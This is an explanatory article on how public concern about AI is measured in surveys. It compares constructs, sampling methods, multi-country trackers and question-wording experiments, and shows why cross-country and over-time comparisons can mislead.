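# Measuring Public Concern About AI Risk Across Countries and Over Time

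## What is being compared when concern about AI is compared?

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry, pessimism or opposition that ordinary people report to pollsters. Journalists and research institutes mostly use the results to rank countries and track trends. In October 2025, for example, the news site Axios ran the headline *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The Pew Research Center, a US polling institute, had found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics, lists India as having the sharpest one-year rise in "concern", 14 percentage points.

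Both statements are based on real survey results, but the two numbers do not belong on the same scale because the surveys asked different questions. Pew's respondents weighed one feeling against another, while the Indian respondents agreed or disagreed that products using AI make them nervous. Writers added the labels "anxiety" and "concern" afterwards.

### Five attitudes under one name

In survey research, an item is a question and its answer options, and a construct is the attitude researchers want the item to measure. Reports on "concern about AI" use items for at least five constructs.

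The simplest thing surveys compare is a feeling. The market-research company Ipsos asks people in some thirty countries whether AI products and services make them nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% said yes in Britain, against a 32-country average of 50%. Ipsos asks about excitement separately, which makes sense because nervous and excited people are often "the same people feeling both emotions", according to its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of American adults in March 2026, found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Since those shares add up to 115%, at least 15% of adults must have been both.

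Pew instead asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), 50% of Americans were more concerned, 10% were more excited and 38% were equally both. The last group includes people with great hopes and great fears as well as people who feel little of either. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report that it was the largest group in 15 of the 25 countries. In South Korea, 61% were equally concerned and excited and 16% were more concerned, 34 points below the US figure. Counting everyone whose concern at least matches their excitement gives 88% for the United States and 77% for South Korea, which reduces the gap to 11 points.

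People can expect AI to do harm without feeling worried about it. In the March poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Answers depend on whose life or which field the pollster names. The share expecting more harm than good was 64% for education and 45% for health care, and 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) treats this item as a judgment about society, separate from willingness to use AI oneself. Feelings and forecasts can also move in opposite directions. Stanford HAI reports that between 2024 and 2025 the share of people whom AI products make nervous rose to 52%, while the share who see more benefits than drawbacks in them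 rose from 55% to 59%.

A judged probability of catastrophe is a numerical forecast. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted an item from a survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The researchers' median answer was 5%. Few polls of the public ask for such a number. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reads this as 73% who believe that the risk exists. That is a fair inference, but it doesn't show how large they think the risk is. One person may be very concerned about a 1% chance and another only somewhat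 concerned about a 30% chance. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) makes the opposite error of reporting a belief as an emotion, since the poll it describes was about whether AI could destroy humanity.

Finally, some polls measure which policies people want. In the September poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, and 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their lives. At least 20% must therefore hold both views, which is more than half of the optimists. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a public that mostly worries about AI models harming people on their own initiative, yet wants development slowed rather than stopped. Academic studies treat concern and policy preferences as separate variables. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses perceived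 risk to predict support for slowing or banning AI. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), support for legal rules depends largely on whether people think existing policy goes far enough, so equally worried publics in countries with different laws may well give different answers about regulation.

An invented respondent shows how far the five can diverge. Marta is a hospital pharmacist who works with an AI tool every day.

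| Construct | Marta's answer | Does she count as "concerned"? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Products using AI make her nervous | Yes |
| Balance of feelings | Equally concerned and excited | No |
| Expected outcome | More good than harm | No |
| Probability of catastrophe | 1% | Hardly |
| Policy wish | The government should regulate AI more | Yes |

Marta's views are consistent. She is nervous because a wrong dose can kill, but she expects colleagues to catch the errors, and she wants a law requiring hospitals to check. A country where everyone shared her views would rank first for nervousness and last for expected harm.

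### How pollsters find people, and find them again

Even a perfectly chosen item yields only the answers of the people who received it. A probability sample is a sample that researchers draw at random from a list or frame covering the population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. The Quinnipiac pollsters, for example, call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer online surveys, from which a company fills quotas for age, sex, region and so on. The quotas make the sample resemble the population on those traits and guarantee nothing about the rest. Roser gives an extreme case: in an opt-in poll 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, and when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. (So "online panel" does not by itself mean "opt-in". Pew recruits its American panel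 mostly by mail to random addresses.)

Survey mode is whether people answer a survey online, by telephone or face to face. It can affect who takes part and what they answer, since some people will disclose things online that they would not tell an interviewer.

A tracker is a survey that repeats the same items at intervals. Most trackers are repeated cross-sections, which survey new people in each wave, whereas a panel study surveys the same people each time. Suppose 50% are worried in each of two years. In a repeated cross-section, this could mean that nobody changed their mind, or that a fifth of the population became worried while another fifth stopped worrying. A panel study can distinguish these cases, but people drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Drawing each wave from the same online panel does not make a survey a panel study unless the researchers follow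 individuals from one wave to the next.

### Taking an observed difference apart

*The total survey error framework*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides survey errors into errors of representation, which concern who answers, and errors of measurement, which concern what researchers learn from the answers. It also separates bias from variance. If researchers could run the same survey 1,000 times, the variance would be the spread of the results, and the bias would be the difference between their average and the truth.

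For a single country one can therefore write the published percentage as the true percentage plus a measurement bias, a bias from who is in the sample, and random sampling error. Subtracting country B's equation from country A's gives the following:

observed difference = true difference in attitude + difference in measurement (wording, translation, scale use) + difference in who is in the sample + sampling error

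The two middle terms depend on the difference between the surveys' biases, so any bias that both surveys share drops out. Flawed surveys can therefore still be compared if they have the same flaws. This is hard to arrange because there are many possible sources of error. The *AAPOR/WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys* (Lyberg, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) presents a scheme with 35 components of error for one survey, each of which has a counterpart in the other country's survey. It uses the term "comparison error" for the error that arises across surveys.

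Here is the calculation with invented numbers, for the share of people who say that AI makes them nervous.

| | Country A | Country B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| Measurement | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| Who is in the sample | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Sampling error | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Published share | 51 | 41 | 10 |

In both countries some people agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads out, which adds 2 points to each result and so doesn't affect the gap between them. In country A the translator chose a word that covers mild unease as well as nervousness, which adds 4 points to that country's result. Both surveys ran online and missed some older, more nervous people, but country B's survey missed more of them, which widens the gap by 2 points. Chance adds 1 more point to the gap. A newspaper would report a gap of 10 points, of which 3 are real.

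The usual significance test does not detect this. With 1,000 respondents in each country and simple random sampling, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.51 × 0.49 / 1,000 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 1,000), or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval then runs from 5.7 to 14.3 points, which excludes both zero and the true value of 3. If 10,000 people were interviewed per country, the gap would settle near 9 points with a margin of only 1.4, so the wrong estimate would look more precise. The published margin of error (3.3 points for the March Quinnipiac poll) covers only the last term, sampling error. The hidden terms can also shrink the gap. If the loose translation had added its 4 points in country B instead, the published gap would have been 2 points, smaller than the real one.

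Adding the errors together is a simplification because they can interact. For example, well-educated city dwellers in an online sample may understand the survey question differently from the people the sample leaves out.

More basically, a "true difference" can exist only if the construct is the same in both places. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, give the example of happiness, which people in some cultures understand as a personal achievement and in others as connectedness with other people. Differences in familiarity may create a similar problem for AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 29% of Germans and 31% of Kenyans were more concerned than excited, but 49% of Kenyans had heard or read nothing at all about AI, compared with 4% of Germans. Pew had described AI in one sentence in the preceding item, and that sentence was presumably most of what many Kenyans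 knew about it. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the two publics share an attitude.

### Countries and years fail in different ways

Translation and scale use are the first problems in a comparison between countries, because their effects cannot cancel out if languages and habits of answering differ. (Measurement invariance is the condition that people with the same attitude give the same expected answers whatever their country or the year.) The next problem is that samples may not represent their populations equally well. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents in one 47-country online survey of workers were disproportionately urban and highly educated. Respondents also decline to answer particular items at very different rates across countries. On Pew's concerned-or-excited item, 26% of Indians and 1% of Americans gave no usable answer. Excluding these people raises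 the Indian share of "more concerned" from 19% to about 26% and barely changes the American share.

Most of this stays the same between two years in one country. The language doesn't change, and if people tended to choose the middle of the scale in 2022, they probably still do in 2026, so that tendency has little effect on the trend. But changes in how a survey is conducted or how people understand its questions can distort a trend. Roser points out that Pew's first American measurement, in 2021, included a short definition of AI before the question and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The 2026 version refers simply to AI, but Pew presents the two as one trend. A pollster may also switch from telephone to online interviews, or change suppliers. Even when the wording stays the same, people may interpret it differently, since a person who thought of speech recognition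 in 2021 may think of chatbots now.

International trends can also mislead because the "global" figure in many reports is an unweighted mean of the national results, which can change when the list of countries changes. If three countries are at 40%, 50% and 60%, the average is 50%. If a country at 70% replaces the first, the average rises to 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Stanford HAI notes that the set of countries in the Ipsos survey has changed over time.

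Sampling error also matters more for trends than for comparisons between continents, because attitudes rarely change as much in six months as they differ from one continent to another. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good went from 55% in March 2026 to 53% in September, which the Quinnipiac University Poll rightly described as little changed.

Comparing changes between countries is often safer than comparing levels. Claiming that nervousness rose more in India than in Japan requires each country's biases to have stayed roughly constant from one year to the next. A claim about levels, such as that Indians are more nervous than Japanese people, requires the much stronger assumption that biases are equal in the two countries. Ranking countries requires that assumption for every pair on the list.

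## Which surveys ask about AI in many countries, and what do they ask?

Most comparisons of national attitudes to AI rely on a few surveys. For the public-opinion chapter of its 2026 report, Stanford HAI drew on three multi-country surveys (the Ipsos AI Monitor, Pew's survey, and a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG) and several other sources. The surveys weren't designed to be used together, and they differ in what respondents are told about AI, which answers they can give, and whether the same question has been asked more than once. These differences determine which comparisons each survey can support.

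### Countries, years or both

The Ipsos AI Monitor compares worry about AI between countries and over time. Its first wave ran from 19 November to 3 December 2021, according to Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development*, and surveyed 19,504 adults under 75 online. Ipsos conducted that wave for the World Economic Forum, which presented the results from 28 countries in *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022). Ipsos has published later waves under its own name. The fifth, in March and April 2026, had 23,532 respondents in 32 countries, or about 735 per country on average. With samples of that size, a difference between two countries would have to be about five percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, even if the samples were simple random ones.

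Google funds a second Ipsos tracker, which is easy to confuse with the first. For the third wave, Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025. The survey covers how people use AI and what they expect from it. The published summary reports excitement about AI tutors, medical diagnosis and cybersecurity, but has no matching figure for worry.

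Pew designed its spring 2025 survey to compare countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on 28,333 adults outside the United States, surveyed between 8 January and 26 April. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries and met them in person in 10 others, while Australians answered through a randomly recruited panel. The American figures come from Pew's own panel, where 5,023 people answered the question on concern in June, 96% of them online. The United States, which is at the top of Pew's table, was therefore surveyed at least six weeks after the other countries and by a different method from nearly all of them.

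The World Risk Poll covers far more countries than any of these. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, pays the polling company Gallup to add questions about risk to its yearly World Poll. The 2019 wave had 154,195 respondents in 142 countries, according to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*. The 2021 wave had 125,911 in 121 countries and territories, according to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022). The poll repeats a core of questions every two years, so researchers can compare both countries and years. But the foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists no questions on AI for 2023 or 2025. The AI series therefore ends in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, although the poll went on to reach 143,000 people in 140 countries in 2025 (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *Global concern about climate change reaches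 record high*).

The World Values Survey also allows comparisons across countries and years, with waves several years apart, but so far only wave 8 covers AI. Flanders and Nungsari used the provisional release of April 2026, which covers 40,960 people in 24 countries. Fieldwork began in 2024 in 16 of them and in 2025 in the other eight. The countries include Andorra and Guatemala but not China, India, Brazil or Germany, and they are not a random sample of the world.

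The Melbourne study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), mainly compares countries. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries completed an online questionnaire, with at least 1,000 in each country. Its main subject is trust in AI, and it has separate parts for employees and students. An appendix to the full report, the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), also tracks key indicators over time in 17 countries.

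| Survey | Years with AI questions | Latest such wave | Mode | Run or paid for by | Useful for comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 2021, then yearly from 2023 | 23,532 people, 32 countries | Mostly online | World Economic Forum (first wave), Ipsos | Countries and years |
| Google/Ipsos | 2023, 2024, 2025 | About 21,000 people, 21 countries | Online | Google | Countries and years, but not worry |
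| Pew, spring 2025 | 2025 | 33,356 people, 25 countries | Telephone, face to face, online | Pew Charitable Trusts | Countries |
| World Risk Poll | 2019, 2021 | 125,911 people, 121 countries | Telephone, face to face | Lloyd's Register Foundation | Countries, and two years |
| World Values Survey, wave 8 | 2024–2025 | 40,960 people, 24 countries | Varies by country | National research teams | Countries |
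| Melbourne/KPMG | 2024–2025, earlier data for 17 countries | 48,340 people, 47 countries | Online | University of Melbourne, KPMG | Countries, and years for 17 of them |

A few other surveys are useful for particular purposes. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier survey by Google and Ipsos, which covered 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. The University of Toronto surveyed people in 21 countries in October and November 2023. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*, the questions covered AI safety, jobs, deepfakes and regulation, and whether people would trust AI to help them choose clothes or a date. The European Union's Eurobarometer covered Europeans' views of robots and AI in 2017. In the Munich Security Index, a yearly poll for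 the Munich Security Conference, people in about a dozen large countries rate a long list of risks that includes AI, so readers can see whether they fear AI more than, say, a trade war.

### What respondents are told about AI

Someone who has barely heard of AI will probably rely on the questionnaire's description of it. The first wave of the AI Monitor described AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence" (Ipsos, *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Respondents then said how much they agreed or disagreed with eight statements, one of which was that products and services using AI make them nervous ("me ponen nervioso" in Ipsos' *Opiniones Globales y Expectativas sobre la IA*, 2022). The headline figure is the share who agree. A person who dreads autonomous weapons but likes the assistant on her phone could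 honestly disagree, because the statement is about products and services, not AI in general.

The Pew questionnaire first describes AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. These examples would give a respondent who knew nothing else about AI little reason to be alarmed. The questionnaire then asks how much people have heard about AI. The next item, on concern and excitement, asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" makes them feel. Four more items ask how much they trust the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI effectively.

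In 2021, the World Risk Poll described AI much more dramatically, as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own," and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the country over the next 20 years. If respondents wanted to know what such machines were, interviewers had to ask them to go by their own understanding, or to say if they had no opinion. Lloyd's Register Foundation, which runs the poll, warns that the definition is broad and that people's understanding may vary widely.

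The World Values Survey asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity, without specifying a country or period. A Kenyan who expects AI to cure diseases in rich countries and destroy jobs at home could reasonably call it good in this survey and harmful in one that asks about Kenya.

In the 2019 survey, by contrast, Kelley and colleagues left AI undefined because people normally meet the term without a definition. They had tried both approaches the year before in a pilot with 1,300 Americans, and later answers were similar with and without a definition. This is somewhat reassuring for surveys in the United States, but it is weak evidence about countries where many respondents have never heard of AI, since Americans in 2018 could mostly rely on what they already knew.

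The same survey let people describe their feelings in their own words. Professional coders read the answers in the original language and assigned them to 92 categories, which the researchers combined into four groups that could overlap: exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic. An open question avoids suggesting words like "nervous" or "concerned" to people, but comparisons between countries then depend on coders in different languages applying the categories in the same way. The coders shared notes, and both the researchers and Ipsos checked samples of their work.

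The items described in this section from the Ipsos Monitor, Pew, the World Risk Poll and the World Values Survey do not mention extinction or a similar catastrophe. A respondent who answers that AI is bad for humanity may be thinking of such a catastrophe, or of unemployment or fake videos.

### What happens to people without an opinion

Surveys can offer people a "not sure" answer, accept one only if they volunteer it, or make them choose. Pew's survey does the first in its items on trust, where interviewers read out "not sure" as one of the answers. It does the second in its item on concern and excitement, which has three answers and a separate code for people who don't know or refuse. In Japan, 1% of respondents gave no answer to the item on concern and excitement, but 37% were not sure whether they trusted the European Union to regulate AI. The question about the European Union is harder,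 but it is still difficult to believe that 99% of Japanese adults had a settled feeling about AI, and "equally concerned and excited" would have been a convenient answer for those who didn't.

In the World Risk Poll, people can say that they have no opinion, that AI will neither help nor harm, or that they don't know. In 2021, 22% of respondents worldwide had no opinion and another 8% did not know or refused to answer. The Google survey seems to have given respondents no such options, since half expected AI at work to create jobs and help workers and the other half expected it to eliminate jobs and hurt them.

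The World Values Survey has a separate code for people who have not heard of AI. Of its 40,960 respondents, 33,803 called AI good or bad, 4,730 had not heard of it, 1,963 did not know, 392 gave no answer, and 72 had missing records because the question was not asked or the data were unavailable. Calculating the share of favourable answers from only those who called AI good or bad leaves out about one respondent in six. The code seems to have worked differently across countries. No respondent in Morocco or Singapore has it, which Flanders and Nungsari say may reflect the questionnaire or its translation rather than universal familiarity with AI. In seven countries, at least 10% of respondents gave no clear answer for reasons other than not having heard of AI.

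Leaving out people without an opinion raises every other share, as with the Indian answers to Pew's question, and the more people are left out, the larger the increase. Suppose that 30 of 100 people think AI is bad, 30 think it is good and 40 have never heard of it. Those who think it is bad make up 30% of the public but 50% of people with an opinion. Both figures are correct, and newspapers may report either as the share who are "negative about AI".

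### Which waves can be compared

The World Risk Poll asked about AI differently in 2019 and 2021, although the answer options and the 20-year horizon stayed the same. In 2019, AI was the last item in a list of three, after genetically modified food and nuclear power. In 2021, the AI question stood alone, and its description of AI included the added words "on their own". The question listed just before it asked whether people would feel safe in a car without a human driver. If interviewers followed that order, respondents in 2021 were thinking about driverless cars just before they were asked about AI.

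How much this mattered is hard to say. Lloyd's Register Foundation compared the two waves using only countries that took part in both, which was the right way to deal with the shorter list, and found little change. But a real change and an effect of the new wording could have cancelled each other out, and two waves are too few to tell. There will be no third to help, at least from the waves held so far. (A note beside the 2019 item gives 2023 as a year in which the poll repeated the question. The list for 2023 does not contain it, and the series at Our World in Data has only 2019 and 2021.)

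The main problem with the Ipsos Monitor is that its list of countries changes. The five waves covered 28, 31, 32, 30 and 32 countries, and the first list included Russia and Saudi Arabia, for instance. Even one wave can have two lists. Ipsos (2025) covered 30 countries in June 2025, and Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) covered 31 in July. One extra country makes little difference. If its result is 20 points above the average of the other 30, the average rises by about 0.6 points. But if four of 28 countries drop out and all four were 20 points below the 28-country average, the average of the remaining 24 is 3.3 points higher, a change as large as many reported trends.

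The year used to label a survey wave can differ from the year of its interviews. Ipsos names the waves of its Monitor after the year of publication, so the "2022" wave contains answers from late 2021. The third wave of the Google survey took place in autumn 2025 but was published in January 2026, and the press release refers to the two earlier waves by publication year in one paragraph and by interview year in another. The Google survey also grew from 17 countries to 21 after its first wave.

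Pew has asked Americans about their concern and excitement over AI for years, but its 25-country survey provides only one data point for other countries. Pew's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reports an older international survey, which asked whether AI was a good or a bad thing for society. Those results can't serve as a second data point, because a judgment about society is a different attitude from a balance of feelings.

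Eurobarometer has a similar break. Its 2012 and 2014 surveys asked Europeans for their view of robots, and its 2017 survey asked about robots and AI together. Someone who liked robot vacuum cleaners but distrusted algorithms couldn't answer the combined question accurately. The series also can't show what Europeans thought of AI before 2017, or separate their views of AI from their views of robots afterwards.

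### How each survey gets a figure for the world

Surveys combine results across countries in three ways, which can produce very different numbers from the same answers. Ipsos reports a country average, in which Singapore counts as much as India. Pew reports the median, the middle value when the countries' results are ranked. The World Risk Poll weights countries by population, so China alone has a major effect on the global result.

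Suppose there are three countries. In the first, with 1.3 billion people, 20% are worried. In the second, with 60 million, 50% are worried, and in the third, with 5 million, 65% are. The average of the three percentages is 45% and the median is 50%. Weighted by population, the average is a little over 21%, because almost everyone lives in the first country.

Only the population-weighted figure estimates the share of people who are worried, and only in the countries surveyed. Ipsos notes that its average doesn't account for population and is not meant as a total result, but headlines about what "the world" thinks tend to leave this out. One extreme country can hardly move the median, but it too can change when the list of countries changes. Flanders and Nungsari give each country in the World Values Survey equal weight, and say that the result describes the average of the 24 samples, not the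 world population.

### What outsiders can check

Published percentages are enough to draw a chart, but researchers need individual respondents' answers to recalculate a result without the people who had no opinion, or to compare only university graduates across countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation makes these answers freely available, and researchers can link them to other answers the same people gave in the Gallup World Poll. The World Values Survey also distributes its data, though the wave 8 file is provisional. Pew normally releases its files some time after the report. Ipsos and Google publish percentages for their trackers, and the Melbourne study is available as a report with indicators for each country.

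The Pew, World Risk Poll and World Values Survey items are all single questions, as is the Ipsos statement about being nervous, which limits research on worry. The other seven statements in the first Ipsos wave don't measure nervousness but concern things like understanding AI or noticing changes in daily life. Researchers can't tell from the answers to a single question whether people in one country are more worried or just agree more readily with statements. For that, they need several questions about the same attitude and each person's answers to all of them. Flanders and Nungsari summarise 192 World Values Survey items on values, science, religion and trust in institutions, but only one item in their analysis asks for an opinion of AI.

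## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

When pollsters measure worry with a single question, any oddity in that question affects the result. The cleanest test of a phrase's effect is a split-ballot experiment, which gives random halves of one sample different versions of a question. Because the halves are random, their opinions should differ only by sampling error, so any larger difference in their answers comes from the wording. The method needs large samples. With 1,000 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, the halves must differ by about 4.4 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

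For some features of wording, nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI questions. The only evidence is a comparison between two surveys that also differ in sample, month or mode, which is weaker than an experiment but still has some value.

### The name of the technology

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included several split-ballot experiments in a survey of 2,000 American adults. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, published the results and questionnaire. In one experiment, they asked people how far they agreed that a technology requires careful management. The technology was AI for a third of them, robots for another third, and "AI and robots" for the rest. 84.4% agreed about AI, 82.0% about robots and 81.5% about "AI and robots". On a scale from −2 to +2, the average was 0.09 points lower for robots than for AI, and 0.03 points lower for "AI and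 robots" than for AI. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This result does not show that the name never matters. With about 660 people per version, the experiment could not rule out a gap of about 6 points between AI and robots in the share agreeing. Nearly everyone with an opinion agreed, whichever noun they saw, so there was little room for a difference to appear. The statement also measures support for a policy, and people can want robots and AI managed carefully for quite different reasons.

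Another experiment suggests that they do have different things in mind. Each respondent saw one of four terms ("artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and ticked which of ten technologies they thought used it. Here are five of the ten, with the percentage of people who ticked each.

| Technology | "AI" | "Automation" | "Machine learning" | "Robotics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
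| Virtual assistants | 63 | 67 | 59 | 45 |
| Google Search | 36 | 52 | 45 | 22 |
| Film and book recommendations | 28 | 45 | 38 | 18 |
| Industrial robots | 40 | 65 | 37 | 68 |
| Social robots | 64 | 64 | 59 | 62 |

The term used in the question made a statistically significant difference for every technology except social robots, nine of the ten, even after GovAI tightened the threshold to account for running ten tests. Some answers were clearly careless. Among people asked about robotics, 32% didn't tick industrial robots, and people who rushed through the questionnaire tended to tick fewer boxes. But carelessness can't explain why the share ticking Google Search was 16 percentage points higher when the question said "automation" instead of "AI", because random assignment spread careless respondents across all four versions.

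Larger effects appear when people judge a particular use of the technology. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, had 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one story, a system evaluates his work by analysing recordings of his customer calls. The researchers changed only the name of the system. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), the average rating was 3.00 when "artificial intelligence" judged Chris, 3.74 when an "algorithm" did and 4.05 when a "sophisticated statistical model" did. The average for a human manager was 5.80. Only about 40 people read each version, so the true gap between AI and the statistical model is probably between roughly 0.4 and 1.7 points.

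In the other story, where the system assigns Chris a machine to check, the order changed. AI scored 5.62 for fairness, and the statistical model scored lowest of all the terms at 5.56. So no fixed correction can turn answers about "algorithms" into answers about "AI". Langer and colleagues were partly repeating an earlier study by another researcher, who had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager for this kind of task. Whether they got the same result depended on what they called the system. They did when they called it a "computer program" or a "robot", but they found significantly lower trust when they called it "AI" or an "algorithm".

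The name had no visible effect on a seven-question scale of procedural justice that the same participants completed. For the evaluation story, the averages on a scale from 1 to 5 were 2.22 for AI and 2.27 for the statistical model. Langer and colleagues suggest that effects of terminology may average out over several questions. If so, that is a strong reason to ask more than one question, but the scale may instead be less sensitive. Even replacing the AI with a human manager moved it by only about half a point, while the same change moved the fairness rating by 2.8.

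Mentioning AI can also change an answer. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, collected 18,758 responses in the United States between July 2020 and April 2021. Some people rated their trust in those in charge of American police precincts, while others were asked about precincts "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". The added words lowered average trust from 4.53 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale, from above the midpoint to below it. Trust fell by 0.42 points for companies and by less for hospitals, but rose slightly for government agencies, which people trusted least to begin with. To check whether any unfamiliar addition would have the same effect, Collins and Jones also tested other phrases. Mentioning mindfulness training lowered trust in the police by 0.03 points, and "machine learning" generally lowered trust in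 institutions less than "Artificial Intelligence" did, although most AI systems of the time used machine learning.

*Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* tested anxiety directly in an experiment with 552 participants. It too found that the term mattered, as people viewed computers more favourably than robots or "new technologies".

Changing the name of the technology sometimes changes what the question is about. In the 2018 survey, Americans were less supportive of developing "high-level machine intelligence", a far more capable technology, than of developing AI, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Respondents were presumably right to treat these as two different questions.

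### Two answer formats, two American figures

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. In the Ipsos AI Monitor a few months earlier, 64% of Americans said that AI products and services make them nervous. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, whereas Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately.

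Both figures could be exactly right about the same people. The invented population of 100 below produces both (leaving out those who give Pew no answer).

| People | Number | Nervous? (Ipsos) | Answer to Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very nervous, hardly excited | 40 | Yes | More concerned |
| Nervous and just as excited | 24 | Yes | Equally both |
| Slightly uneasy, not excited at all | 12 | No | More concerned |
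| Calm and excited | 9 | No | More excited |
| Little feeling either way | 15 | No | Equally both |

The first two rows add up to 64 people who are nervous, and the first and third add up to 52 who are more concerned than excited. With these totals, anywhere from 16 to 52 people could belong to both groups.

Suppose ten people from the first row discover an AI tool they love but remain as nervous as before. Pew's figure falls from 52 to 42, while Ipsos' stays at 64. If instead the twelve slightly uneasy people become nervous, Ipsos' figure rises to 76 and Pew's stays at 52. A constant correction, such as subtracting 12 points from every Ipsos result, therefore can't convert one series into the other.

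Joining the Pew and Ipsos series would fill gaps in each, but it can distort the trend. A chart that started with Pew's 2021 figure of 37% and ended with Ipsos' 64% would show concern rising by 27 points in five years, while Pew's own figures show a rise of 15. The other 12 points come from switching surveys. To link the series properly, researchers would have to put each question to a random half of the same sample, and do so in more than one year, since the relationship between the two questions' results can change.

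Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but marks the 2024 figure with an asterisk because the question changed. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The older wording counts anyone who had tried a chatbot once, so regular use may have risen by more than 16 points.

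The two formats also measure a divided public differently. Across the countries in its 2026 survey, Ipsos found almost as many people excited by AI as nervous about it. In Pew's format, a country with similar results could have nearly everyone in the "equally both" group, or it could be split into two opposed groups with nobody in the middle.

Two other American polls give a rough idea of how many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) reports that when people could call AI's impact on society mixed, a majority did so, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, which asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's own lives, 53% said harm and 34% said good. The overall negative share was much higher in the Quinnipiac poll, but among people who took a side, 78%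 were negative in the Ipsos survey and 61% in the Quinnipiac poll. Perhaps mild optimists are especially likely to choose "mixed". It also matters a good deal that Ipsos asked about society and Quinnipiac about people's own lives.

### Whose risk, and when

*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Thirty-five percent chose one of the two highest answers for their own lives, and 55% did so for society. Of all participants, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, 54% were equally concerned, and 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

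These answers can be consistent. A retired teacher can't lose her job to AI, but she may well worry about her former pupils. Still, the 20-point gap may be somewhat inflated, because everyone answered both questions and may have wanted to contrast them. A split-ballot survey, in which each half of the sample sees only one question, would show whether it is.

The gap between one's country and the world is smaller. Respondents to the 2018 American survey rated how likely each of 13 problems that AI might cause was to affect large numbers of people in the United States and around the world. They rated 11 of the 13 significantly more likely to do so worldwide. Most of those differences were between 2 and 4 percentage points, but the difference for autonomous weapons was 7.6 points. There was no significant difference for driverless cars.

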